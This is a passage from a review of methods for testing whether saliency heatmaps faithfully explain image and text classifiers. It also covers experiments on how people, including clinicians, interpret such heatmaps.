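Even an accurate, well-drawn heatmap may reflect the photograph more than anything the network learned. To check, researchers change one thing, most often the network's weights, keep everything else the same and compare the maps before and after. A visible feature that remains doesn't depend on what they changed, while one that disappears does, though it may still mislead. These conclusions apply only to the feature tested, because a map can keep its outline under new weights but lose its original signs.

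These tests are stricter than the causal condition for content-bearing features, because a feature may follow the reported quantity exactly while that quantity mostly follows the photograph. For example, in a linear model with three pixels of brightness 0, 10 and 200, gradient times input gives 0, −20 and 200 if the weights are 3, −2 and 1, and 0, 40 and −400 if they are −1, 4 and −2. If a program drops the signs and scales each map to its own maximum, both maps become 0, 0.1 and 1, although the two models respond to the second and third pixels in opposite ways. A signed map would show this difference by swapping red and blue.

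### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known of these tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They replaced Inception v3's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output until nothing learned was left, and computed new maps at each stage. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others as trained.

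They measured how similar each new map was to the original in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels by value, with or without signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares averages, variation and pattern within small patches. Another measure compares the directions of edges. The choice of measure matters a great deal, since the rank correlation between the two three-pixel maps above is 1 without signs and −1 with them.

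In another test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should therefore look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
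|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | patches become more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs change almost at once, but the object's outline remains | signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but most of the digit is still marked |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM fail. With integrated gradients, a bird's shape was still recognisable after they randomised several blocks of the network. A viewer could easily have mistaken that map for an explanation of a working classifier.

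Grad-CAM passed less clearly than it appears in the table. Measured by SSIM, its maps from Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. A likely reason is that a coarse grid enlarged to the size of a photograph hardly varies within a small patch, and two nearly flat patches get a high SSIM score. The bright region can change position while the smoothness from the enlargement stays the same.

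Edges can appear even when a network has learned nothing. Suppose a network slides one small filter across an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is then the sum of the filter weights that touch it in active windows. In a uniform area, every window is alike, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, some windows switch on or off. Take a row of pixels with values 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6 and a filter with weights 1, −3, 1. The four windows give −2, 2, −10 and −6, so only the second is active, and the gradient map is

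0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0

The map marks the step from dark to light even though the weights were arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also show that an ordinary edge detector produces images strikingly like some attribution maps.

Multiplying by the input also brings the photograph's edges into the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that this makes maps look similar whatever the model's weights, and that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

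### Why guided backpropagation keeps its crisp edges

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures than the ordinary gradient, often with sharp whiskers and eyes, by changing the backward pass through each ReLU. Ordinarily, the gradient from the layer above passes through if the unit was active. In guided backpropagation, that gradient must also be positive. In DeconvNet, an older method, it only has to be positive.

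| Unit's input | Arriving gradient | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule seems to select evidence in favour of the class. But Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a network with random weights it approximately reconstructs the photograph. They began with a network that has one layer of filters, whose class score is

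S = Σ Vᵢⱼ × ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a small image patch, wᵢ is a filter, and Vᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the two to the score. For each patch, guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter that has a positive Vᵢⱼ by that weight, then adds up the results.

For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the network has two copies of each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), one with V = 1 and one with V = −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active on this patch. Guided backpropagation keeps their copies with V = 1, which sum to (2, 0), twice the original patch. The ordinary gradient also subtracts the copies with V = −1, which leaves (0, 0).

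With real random weights, the cancellation is incomplete and the ordinary gradient is noise. But the random filters that respond to a patch are, on average, aligned with that patch. With enough filters, the guided map therefore approaches the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

Small filters make this easy because a window of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours holds only 27 numbers. Nie and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 filters are enough for a close match. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 larger filters produced a recognisable cat, whereas a random network with all 4,096 hidden units connected to the whole image produced only noise.

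In a trained network, guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the image, because the learned filters don't respond to every patch. When Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights, the guided map reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, but with trained weights much of the background disappeared. They then loaded the trained weights only up to a chosen layer. Loading them into each further group of convolutional layers removed more background, while loading them into the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference.

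The crisp edges in a guided map therefore come from the photograph, while the blank background depends partly on what the convolutional layers learned. Neither does much to explain the predicted class. Nie and colleagues turned a photograph of a panda into an adversarial example that VGG-16 classified as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed.

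### Objections to the randomisation tests

A saliency map may look the same for a trained network and a random one because it is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. If a random network responds to the digit at all, its map will highlight the digit, as will a correct map of a trained network. Many ImageNet photographs also have one object in the centre, so they may cause the same problem.

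They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a certain group of classes determined the label. A network trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of one not trained for the task highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass this version of the test.

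The evidence consists of example maps. They refute the claim that guided maps never depend on what the network learned, but they don't show that the fine lines inside the espresso cup depend on it. Learned filters can determine which part of a photograph remains in the map, as Nie and colleagues found, while the photograph supplies the detail within that part. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that passing the test is too weak a requirement to show which of two methods is better.

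Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test can even favour a useless map. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. If the maps still have something in common after randomisation, with a covariance of 0.02, the result is 0.51. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the result is 0.01. A low result counts as a good one in this test, so a program that draws random dots without looking at the network gets an excellent score. Gradient maps, which are noisy, benefit from this too.

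Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because the network doesn't. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the score depend on it. Places with strong activations also tend to stay influential. By their theorem, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted unit. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changed was correct.

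Another test replaces the regions that a map rates highest with blurred copies and measures how much the network's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, the reverse of their ranking under the randomisation test. But guided maps mark places rich in edges, and blurring edges on the main object is likely to lower a classifier's confidence whichever class the map was meant to explain, so a good score here doesn't mean that the maps are specific to a class.

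Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They recommend keeping the signs in the comparison, since integrated gradients then passes. They also propose ignoring pixels to which the lower layers don't respond and leaving out whatever travels through skip connections. They acknowledge that such versions of the test are hard to define precisely or need tailoring to each architecture.

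*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes the maps instead of the test. It compares the gradients of all the class scores and blanks out pixels that seem irrelevant to the chosen class, which allows gradient times input to pass. But if the weights are random, the choice of pixels to blank out is probably close to random too, so some of the improvement may come from added noise.

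The original procedure is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a new kind of transformer layer by layer, compared the maps while ignoring the signs of their values, and found little similarity. This result shows only that the map depends on the weights. It is not enough to support the paper's interpretation that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees, because random noise would also have shown little similarity.

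### Planting the right answer

Testing whether a map is correct, not just responsive, requires a network whose basis for its predictions is known. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) forced a network to rely on a particular alteration to its images. They took photographs of two similar species of bird and labeled them "positive" or "negative" at random, so the birds were useless for predicting the label. They then altered part of every positive image by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that labels more than 95% of new images correctly must be using the alteration, because it could get only about half of them right from the birds.

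Of 100 networks, 70 reached that level. For each of the 70, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of a map's total absolute value that lay inside the altered region. Ideally this would be close to 100%. SHAP, the best of five methods, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random values would have scored 40%. No method came close to 100% consistently, and the results varied with the type of alteration.

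A map's score on this measure depends both on how strongly it marks the altered region and on how blank it leaves the rest of the image. Suppose the region has 2,000 pixels with a value of 1, and the other 48,176 pixels have a value of 0.02. The region is 50 times as bright as its surroundings, so a reader would easily find it. But the faint pixels add up to about 964, so the region holds only 67% of the total. A reader may therefore look in the right place even when the share is low. A low share still shows that the faint marks elsewhere shouldn't count as evidence of reliance, because using those pixels would barely have helped the network.

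Other results from the same experiments are stronger evidence against the maps. As a network learns to use the alteration, its accuracy rises, and the altered region's share of the map should rise too. That share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Maps also tended to miss the region when the network answered "negative" because the watermark was absent. The network may answer "negative" by default when it finds no watermark, so a correct map would highlight a place where nothing is visible.

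Zhou and colleagues also tested attention maps over text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the shading barely distinguished the only words that predicted the label from the rest.

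Earlier tests with planted features were less strict. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built images and networks in which the relative importance of features was supposedly known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that when an object and its background both predict the label, a network may use only one of them, so the "right" answer is a guess. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this problem by making both the data and the networks entirely synthetic, but its settings look primitive compared with real photographs.

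### Gradients in places where nothing was found

A gradient map can highlight a place because the evidence might have been there. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) demonstrated this with images made of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same square pattern in every image.

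The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers, so they must have relied on the digit. But their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on images with the digit always on top, the maps highlighted only the top block. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images.

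A linear model with two positions is enough to produce the effect. Let one position hold 1 or −1, which gives the class, and let the other hold 0. The model

S = x₁ + x₂

always gets the class right. For the image (1, 0), the whole score comes from x₁, but the gradient is 1 at both positions. The gradient at x₂ is correct, because a 1 or −1 there would have changed the score. It is only wrong to conclude that the model found something there.

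A more flexible network could avoid this but doesn't necessarily. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of their images, a very wide network with one hidden layer can learn a solution whose gradients are equally large wherever the signal might appear and zero everywhere else. The map then correctly shows where the signal can appear across the whole set of images, but it doesn't help locate the signal, even roughly, in a particular image.

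Networks trained to resist adversarial examples produced much better maps, which showed the digit and left the other block dark. Shah and colleagues found a similar difference on ordinary photographs. They trained new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest. When the gradients came from standard ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients led to higher accuracy on two photograph datasets when less than 40% of each image was kept. For the resistant networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, as one would expect.

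The two-block experiment is stronger evidence than the retraining test. Training a new network shows how much information the remaining pixels hold, but the original network may have used other information that is just as good. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to retraining tests in general.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

People often want heatmaps to reveal shortcuts they don't already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding the cue to other images made the network predict the associated class more than 85% of the time. The normal networks used for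 comparison did so less than 10% of the time.

They then used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. The results for the tag, in images that contained it, were as follows.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
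| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The normal networks scored nearly as high as the networks that relied on the tag, and for gradients on dogs they scored higher. They would have scored close to zero if the maps had shown reliance. Some of this similarity may come from areas that are blank in both the map and the ideal. But the small gap between the two kinds of network means that a bright tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for both kinds of network, which makes sense if it draws any sharp-edged object in the image.

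Stripes gave much the same results as the tag, but no method reliably revealed that a model depended on the blurred background. Even a perfect map could only mark the background, not show that the model relied on its blur rather than its colour or content.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps for such images gave no clear sign that a network relied on the tag. The gradient maps of reliant and normal networks were only weakly similar (SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42), but this difference doesn't reveal a tag that isn't in the picture, and users seldom have a normal network to compare with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue if the user examines images containing it and the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about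 detecting unknown cues and proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods do it.

### Comparing maps with marks made by people

For most real networks, nobody knows what a correct heatmap would look like, so researchers often compare heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts. Saporta and colleagues (2022) did this for chest X-rays in the study behind the Harvard Medical School article on heat maps. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on networks trained to recognise ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark.

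One of their measures was overlap, the ratio of shared to total area that Zhao and colleagues also used. The other was only whether the map's highest point fell inside the outline, so a map with a completely wrong shape could pass. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. This is to be expected from a map with so few independent values, which can indicate an area of the lung but not trace the edge of a small lesion.

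*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) tested seven methods on paintings, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The prompts named things such as an angel, a saint or an ointment jar. For each map, a program drew a box around the largest bright region and compared it with a box marked on the painting. Schneider chose the most favourable brightness cutoff for each method.

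The results depend heavily on how much overlap is required. Two boxes of the same size, offset by half their width, share half a box and together cover one and a half, so their overlap is 0.33. They pass at a limit of 0.3 and fail at 0.5. A box can therefore pass the lower limit by being in roughly the right place, while the higher limit requires a closer match in extent. The results below are for ArtDL, the collection on which the methods did better.

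| Method | Overlap of at least 0.3 | Overlap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery, all objects | 52% | 30% |
| CLIP Surgery, large objects | 75% | 53% |
| CLIP Surgery, small objects | 21% | 7% |
| Grad-CAM, all objects | 27% | 7% |

CLIP Surgery, a method designed for CLIP, was the most accurate overall. On the other collection, IconArt, it reached only 29% at the lower limit and 15% at the higher one. Drawing a single box penalises a map that correctly marks several angels, so these figures may understate how often the bright regions fell on the right things.

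When a saliency map doesn't match an expert's outline, the cause can be the map or the model. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and may never have learned what an ointment jar looks like in a religious painting. If it matched the prompt to the saint holding the jar, a map that highlights the saint is correct. A chest X-ray network may similarly rely on a hospital tag instead of the lung. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's regions matched the radiologists' better when the network was more confident, which suggests that the network caused some of the mismatches.

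A match between the map and the expert's outline can be just as ambiguous, because the outline only shows where the object is. A map that always highlights the centre of the picture will match whenever the object is there, whatever the network used. To find out what the network used, a researcher can cover the object and run the network again, then do the same with the highlighted region. If covering the object lowers the score sharply and covering the highlighted region does nothing, the map has probably missed what mattered. If only covering the highlighted region lowers the score sharply, the network was probably using something other than the object. The patch itself can disturb the network, so it is best to try more than one kind.

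### Where the newest methods stand

Most recent benchmarks use a similar approach on a larger scale, removing parts of an image in the order that a map ranks them. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches of each photograph one by one from a vision transformer's input. If the map is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked patches are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The score is the difference between the areas under the two accuracy curves, so a random ranking would average about zero.

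| Method | ImageNet | Photographs from two classes (VOC) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 |

BiCAM, the paper's own method, keeps both positive and negative contributions. It performs much better than attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, but only slightly better than AGCAM. On ImageNet, AGCAM was slightly better at picking out the most important patches, but BiCAM scored higher overall because it was better at identifying the least important ones. All these methods rank patches much better than chance, but a test that removes whole patches can't show whether any detail within a patch is meaningful.

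*Saliency-R1* (2026) applied similar tests to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images in words. It removed the highest-ranked 5%, 15% or 30% of pixels and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. The paper's own method matched or beat six others, including Grad-CAM and raw attention, on three sets of 1,000 images. On one set, its lead over the next best method shrank from 5.5 points with 5% removed to 2.6 points with 30% removed, so its advantage there was mainly in choosing the few most important pixels.

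These scores depend on how the test is designed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists design choices such as the size of the removed image pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. Replacing pixels with a fixed value such as black can produce images unlike any the network saw in training, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Some newer tests therefore replace the removed pixels with more natural values.

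Removing parts one at a time also works poorly when evidence is duplicated. Suppose a network answers "dog" if it can see at least one of two eyes. Removing the first eye changes nothing, but removing the second changes the answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test would wrongly count whichever eye was removed first as unimportant, even if a map correctly gave both the same value. They recommend training a similar network that has to use a known feature, and checking whether the chosen method highlights it, before relying on a heatmap.

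## Experiments on readers: what people infer from heatmaps

A heatmap can pass all these tests and still mislead people. To find out what people infer from heatmaps, researchers have to show them some and give them a task with right and wrong answers. Asking people whether they like or trust a map is easier, but their answers may depend more on how the map looks than on what they learned from it.

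### Predicting what a network will answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict an image classifier's outputs. They adapted VGG-16 to recognise 20 kinds of object and deliberately left its accuracy below the best achievable, so that it would have weaknesses to discover. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat in each of seven new photographs, and whether it would detect a horse in each of seven others. They saw each photograph alongside 12 similar ones from the training set, with the network's outputs for those 12. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of them, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three.

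Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each of the 12 examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the pixels. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so participants had to work out from the examples what the network responds to.

Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a difference of less than one of the 14 photographs. The network was wrong about eight of the photographs, so someone who always expected a mistake would have scored 57%. Half of the participants also saw bar charts of the network's class scores, which made no significant difference.

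Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be right on 67% of the photographs when it was right on 43%. They predicted 79% of its correct answers, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49% for false alarms and 44% for misses, which seem to be the figures for participants who saw maps. If so, those without maps scored about 45% and 30%, and the maps mostly helped participants predict misses. This is tentative, because Alqaraawi and colleagues did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

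Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Those with maps more often named things a map can highlight, such as legs, tails, bellies and outlines, while those without maps more often mentioned the background and colours. People seem to have looked at where the colour fell and named the body part underneath. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this may draw attention away from contrast and lighting, which can affect a network's answer but don't belong to any particular pixel. Someone who correctly notices that the tail matters still doesn't know how far the score would fall if a horse had no visible tail.

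The study covered only two classes, one network and one kind of map. Alqaraawi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which explanations did better. The classifier in that experiment had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants saw ten of its predictions, then saw explanations of the same predictions, and trusted the classifier less afterwards, as they should have. But this was an easy case, with only two classes and a shortcut that anyone could recognise once the explanation highlighted it.

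### Long words look more important

Text heatmaps make it easier to isolate what readers respond to, because an experimenter can give any word any shade. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to a model that judges whether a review is positive. The model did not exist, and the shades were random, so a word's colour had no connection with its length or meaning.

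From the 7,500 ratings, the researchers estimated the effect of each property of a word while holding the others constant. Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should have, but several other properties also mattered:

- Ratings rose with a word's length up to about eight letters. In the typeface they used, the coloured box behind "excellent" is three times as wide as the one behind "bad", so a longer word puts more red on the screen.
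- The same shade got lower ratings in longer sentences and when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than more neutral ones.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the experiment.

The width of a coloured box is incidental, like the printed size of the cells in an image heatmap, yet it changed what people thought the model had done. The effect of emotional meaning fits Yang and colleagues' theory that people compare an explanation with the one they would have given. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would matter to the model. Comparing a word's shade with the shades around it is more defensible, because many programs scale each passage separately, so their colours have only a relative meaning.

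Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 people and integrated gradients from a real model. Apart from colour, only word length affected ratings in all three studies. The evidence for the other effects is weaker, as each appeared in only one or two of them. The studies also can't measure how far off a reader was, because no shade has a correct rating on the 1 to 7 scale.

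*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. It again found an effect of word length, and also an effect of neighbouring words. With random shading, a word's rating shifted towards the shade of the word on its left if the two belonged to the same phrase, so a dark "New" could make a paler "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, making a word stand out by contrast. When the shades came from SHAP, ratings shifted towards the shade of words on the right instead. It is fairly clear that neighbours influence readers, but the direction of that influence in a given case is not.

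Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in their third study. The first replaced the shading with a bar chart above the text, and giving every word a bar of the same width removed the effect of word length. The second used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made their shades lighter or darker to compensate. It stopped the drift over time but replaced the effect of word length with a different distortion that was just as strong. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. People still judged words relative to each other when they saw the bars, although the researchers had expected the fixed scale from 0 to 1 to prevent this.

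Adjusting the colours also misleads careful readers, because anyone who uses the colour bar will get the wrong number for every word that the program has made lighter or darker. Showing the numbers as bars avoids this problem because it changes only how they appear.

### Do people prefer more faithful maps?

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had cleaner gradient maps than ordinary networks, and also tested what people thought of the maps. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 gradient maps, made from 20 small pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles with three networks per picture. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. They did not know which network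 a map came from.

The table lists their average ratings with two measurements from the same paper. The faithfulness score comes from a test that replaces a map's top-ranked pixels, and a higher score is better. The last two columns give the score or accuracy for pictures of clothing first, then for colour photographs.

| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
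| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.22, 0.20 | 89.9%, 90.9% |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 2.99 | 3.08 | 0.21, 0.23 | 79.9%, 80.5% |
| The same, with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 0.23, 0.24 | 80.3%, 80.8% |

The students preferred the cleaner maps. When they saw all three side by side, 58% chose the smoothed version as the easiest to understand and only 15% chose the ordinary one. Many called the ordinary maps too noisy, and one praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object". The students seem to have favoured maps that had little speckle and fit the object's shape well.

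The preference is only loosely related to faithfulness. People rated maps from the adversarially trained network about a point higher than maps from the ordinary one, but the higher-rated maps were slightly less faithful for clothing and only slightly more faithful for photographs. They were also less stable relative to the network's output, which nobody could have noticed from a single map. The comparison is rough because the paper reports averages rather than ratings for each picture, and because removing pixels may affect one network more than another for reasons unrelated to the map. Still, the differences in faithfulness look far too small to explain a one-point difference in ratings.

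Students trusted the attack-resistant networks more, although these were ten percentage points less accurate on normal pictures. Someone worried about attacks could have good reason to trust them more, since they identified 68% of the clothing correctly on adversarial examples, compared with about 10% for the ordinary network. But the students were rating maps, which didn't show how accurate the networks were on either kind of picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention a similar result from an experiment on detecting deceptive reviews, in which highlighted words made people trust a model's predictions more even when the experimenters had chosen the words at random.

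### Answers that an explanation doesn't contain

Readers may also understand what an explanation shows but still infer things that it doesn't. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with charts for a credit-scoring model. The charts are simpler than heatmaps but show some of the same quantities. One type gives each feature's contribution to an applicant's score, calculated with SHAP. Another lists the smallest changes that would raise the score to a target. The third plots how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

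In one interview study, nine people with no training in machine learning looked at one chart at a time and answered questions about which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or harmed the applicant, whether raising it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change. No single chart contained the answers to all four. Participants mostly read the visible information correctly, but when a chart lacked an answer, they seldom noticed and usually worked one out from their own assumptions.

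Four of the nine assumed that if a feature had a negative contribution, increasing it would improve the score. That doesn't follow, just as a pixel's positive attribution doesn't imply, in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, that brightening it will raise the class score. With the curves, all nine used slope or shape to judge which features had mattered most. A slope is a rate, so this is the same mistake as assuming that the largest gradient in a heatmap marks the largest contribution.

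More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When participants saw all three charts together, they tended to rely on their favourite and treat any agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart did not help much either, because it never explained why their earlier inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that first checks whether the chart a user is viewing can answer their question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and supplies a chart that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either contribution charts or curves. One group had only the chart and a short note explaining it, another also had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits, and a third had the full Explanation Navigator. The chatbot groups practised on two applicants, asking at least five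 questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. Six of these questions couldn't be answered from the chart, and the correct response was to say so. The table shows how often participants did.

| Support during practice | Contribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
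| Chatbot that explains limits and supplies another chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People in the chatbot groups were about 80% accurate on the questions that a contribution chart could answer, compared with 68% for the group with only a note, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. Their six or seven minutes with the chatbot gave them more practice, which may explain part of their lead over the note group. Practice is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two chatbot groups, since people spent only about a minute longer with the full version.

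Even after the full version, participants gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They also took the test straight after practising, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. A credit chart with six named features leaves less room for interpretation than a heatmap, in which a reader has to decide what each region is before working out what effect it had.

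Professional experience doesn't prevent such problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools and surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other fits models that add up a separate curve for each feature. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. These weren't image heatmaps either, but data scientists could be expected to know how to read them.

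### Clinicians who used heatmaps

Unlike most of these participants, doctors know a great deal about what the images show. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of clinicians and finds that about 73% of the studies used heatmaps or other displays of feature importance. Clinicians usually rated these displays well. In one study, 97 clinicians found Grad-CAM easy to understand and trustworthy.

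Tests of accuracy were less encouraging. In one of the more rigorous studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed correctly 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Almost all the improvement therefore came from the prediction. When the map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

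Other studies did find a benefit. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency masks than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. If the masks had only made the AI more persuasive, the radiologists would have followed its mistakes more often too.

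One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can check a highlighted spot for a lesion without knowing how the network reached its answer, or even whether the map is faithful. A highlighted area on a brain scan is less useful if the diagnosis depends on a pattern that the surgeon can't confirm by looking.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* also reports a benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% with it, while their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read the images without the maps first, so some of the gain in speed and accuracy may come from seeing each image a second time. The maps also showed where the model had found a tumour, so a box around the same place might have helped just as much.

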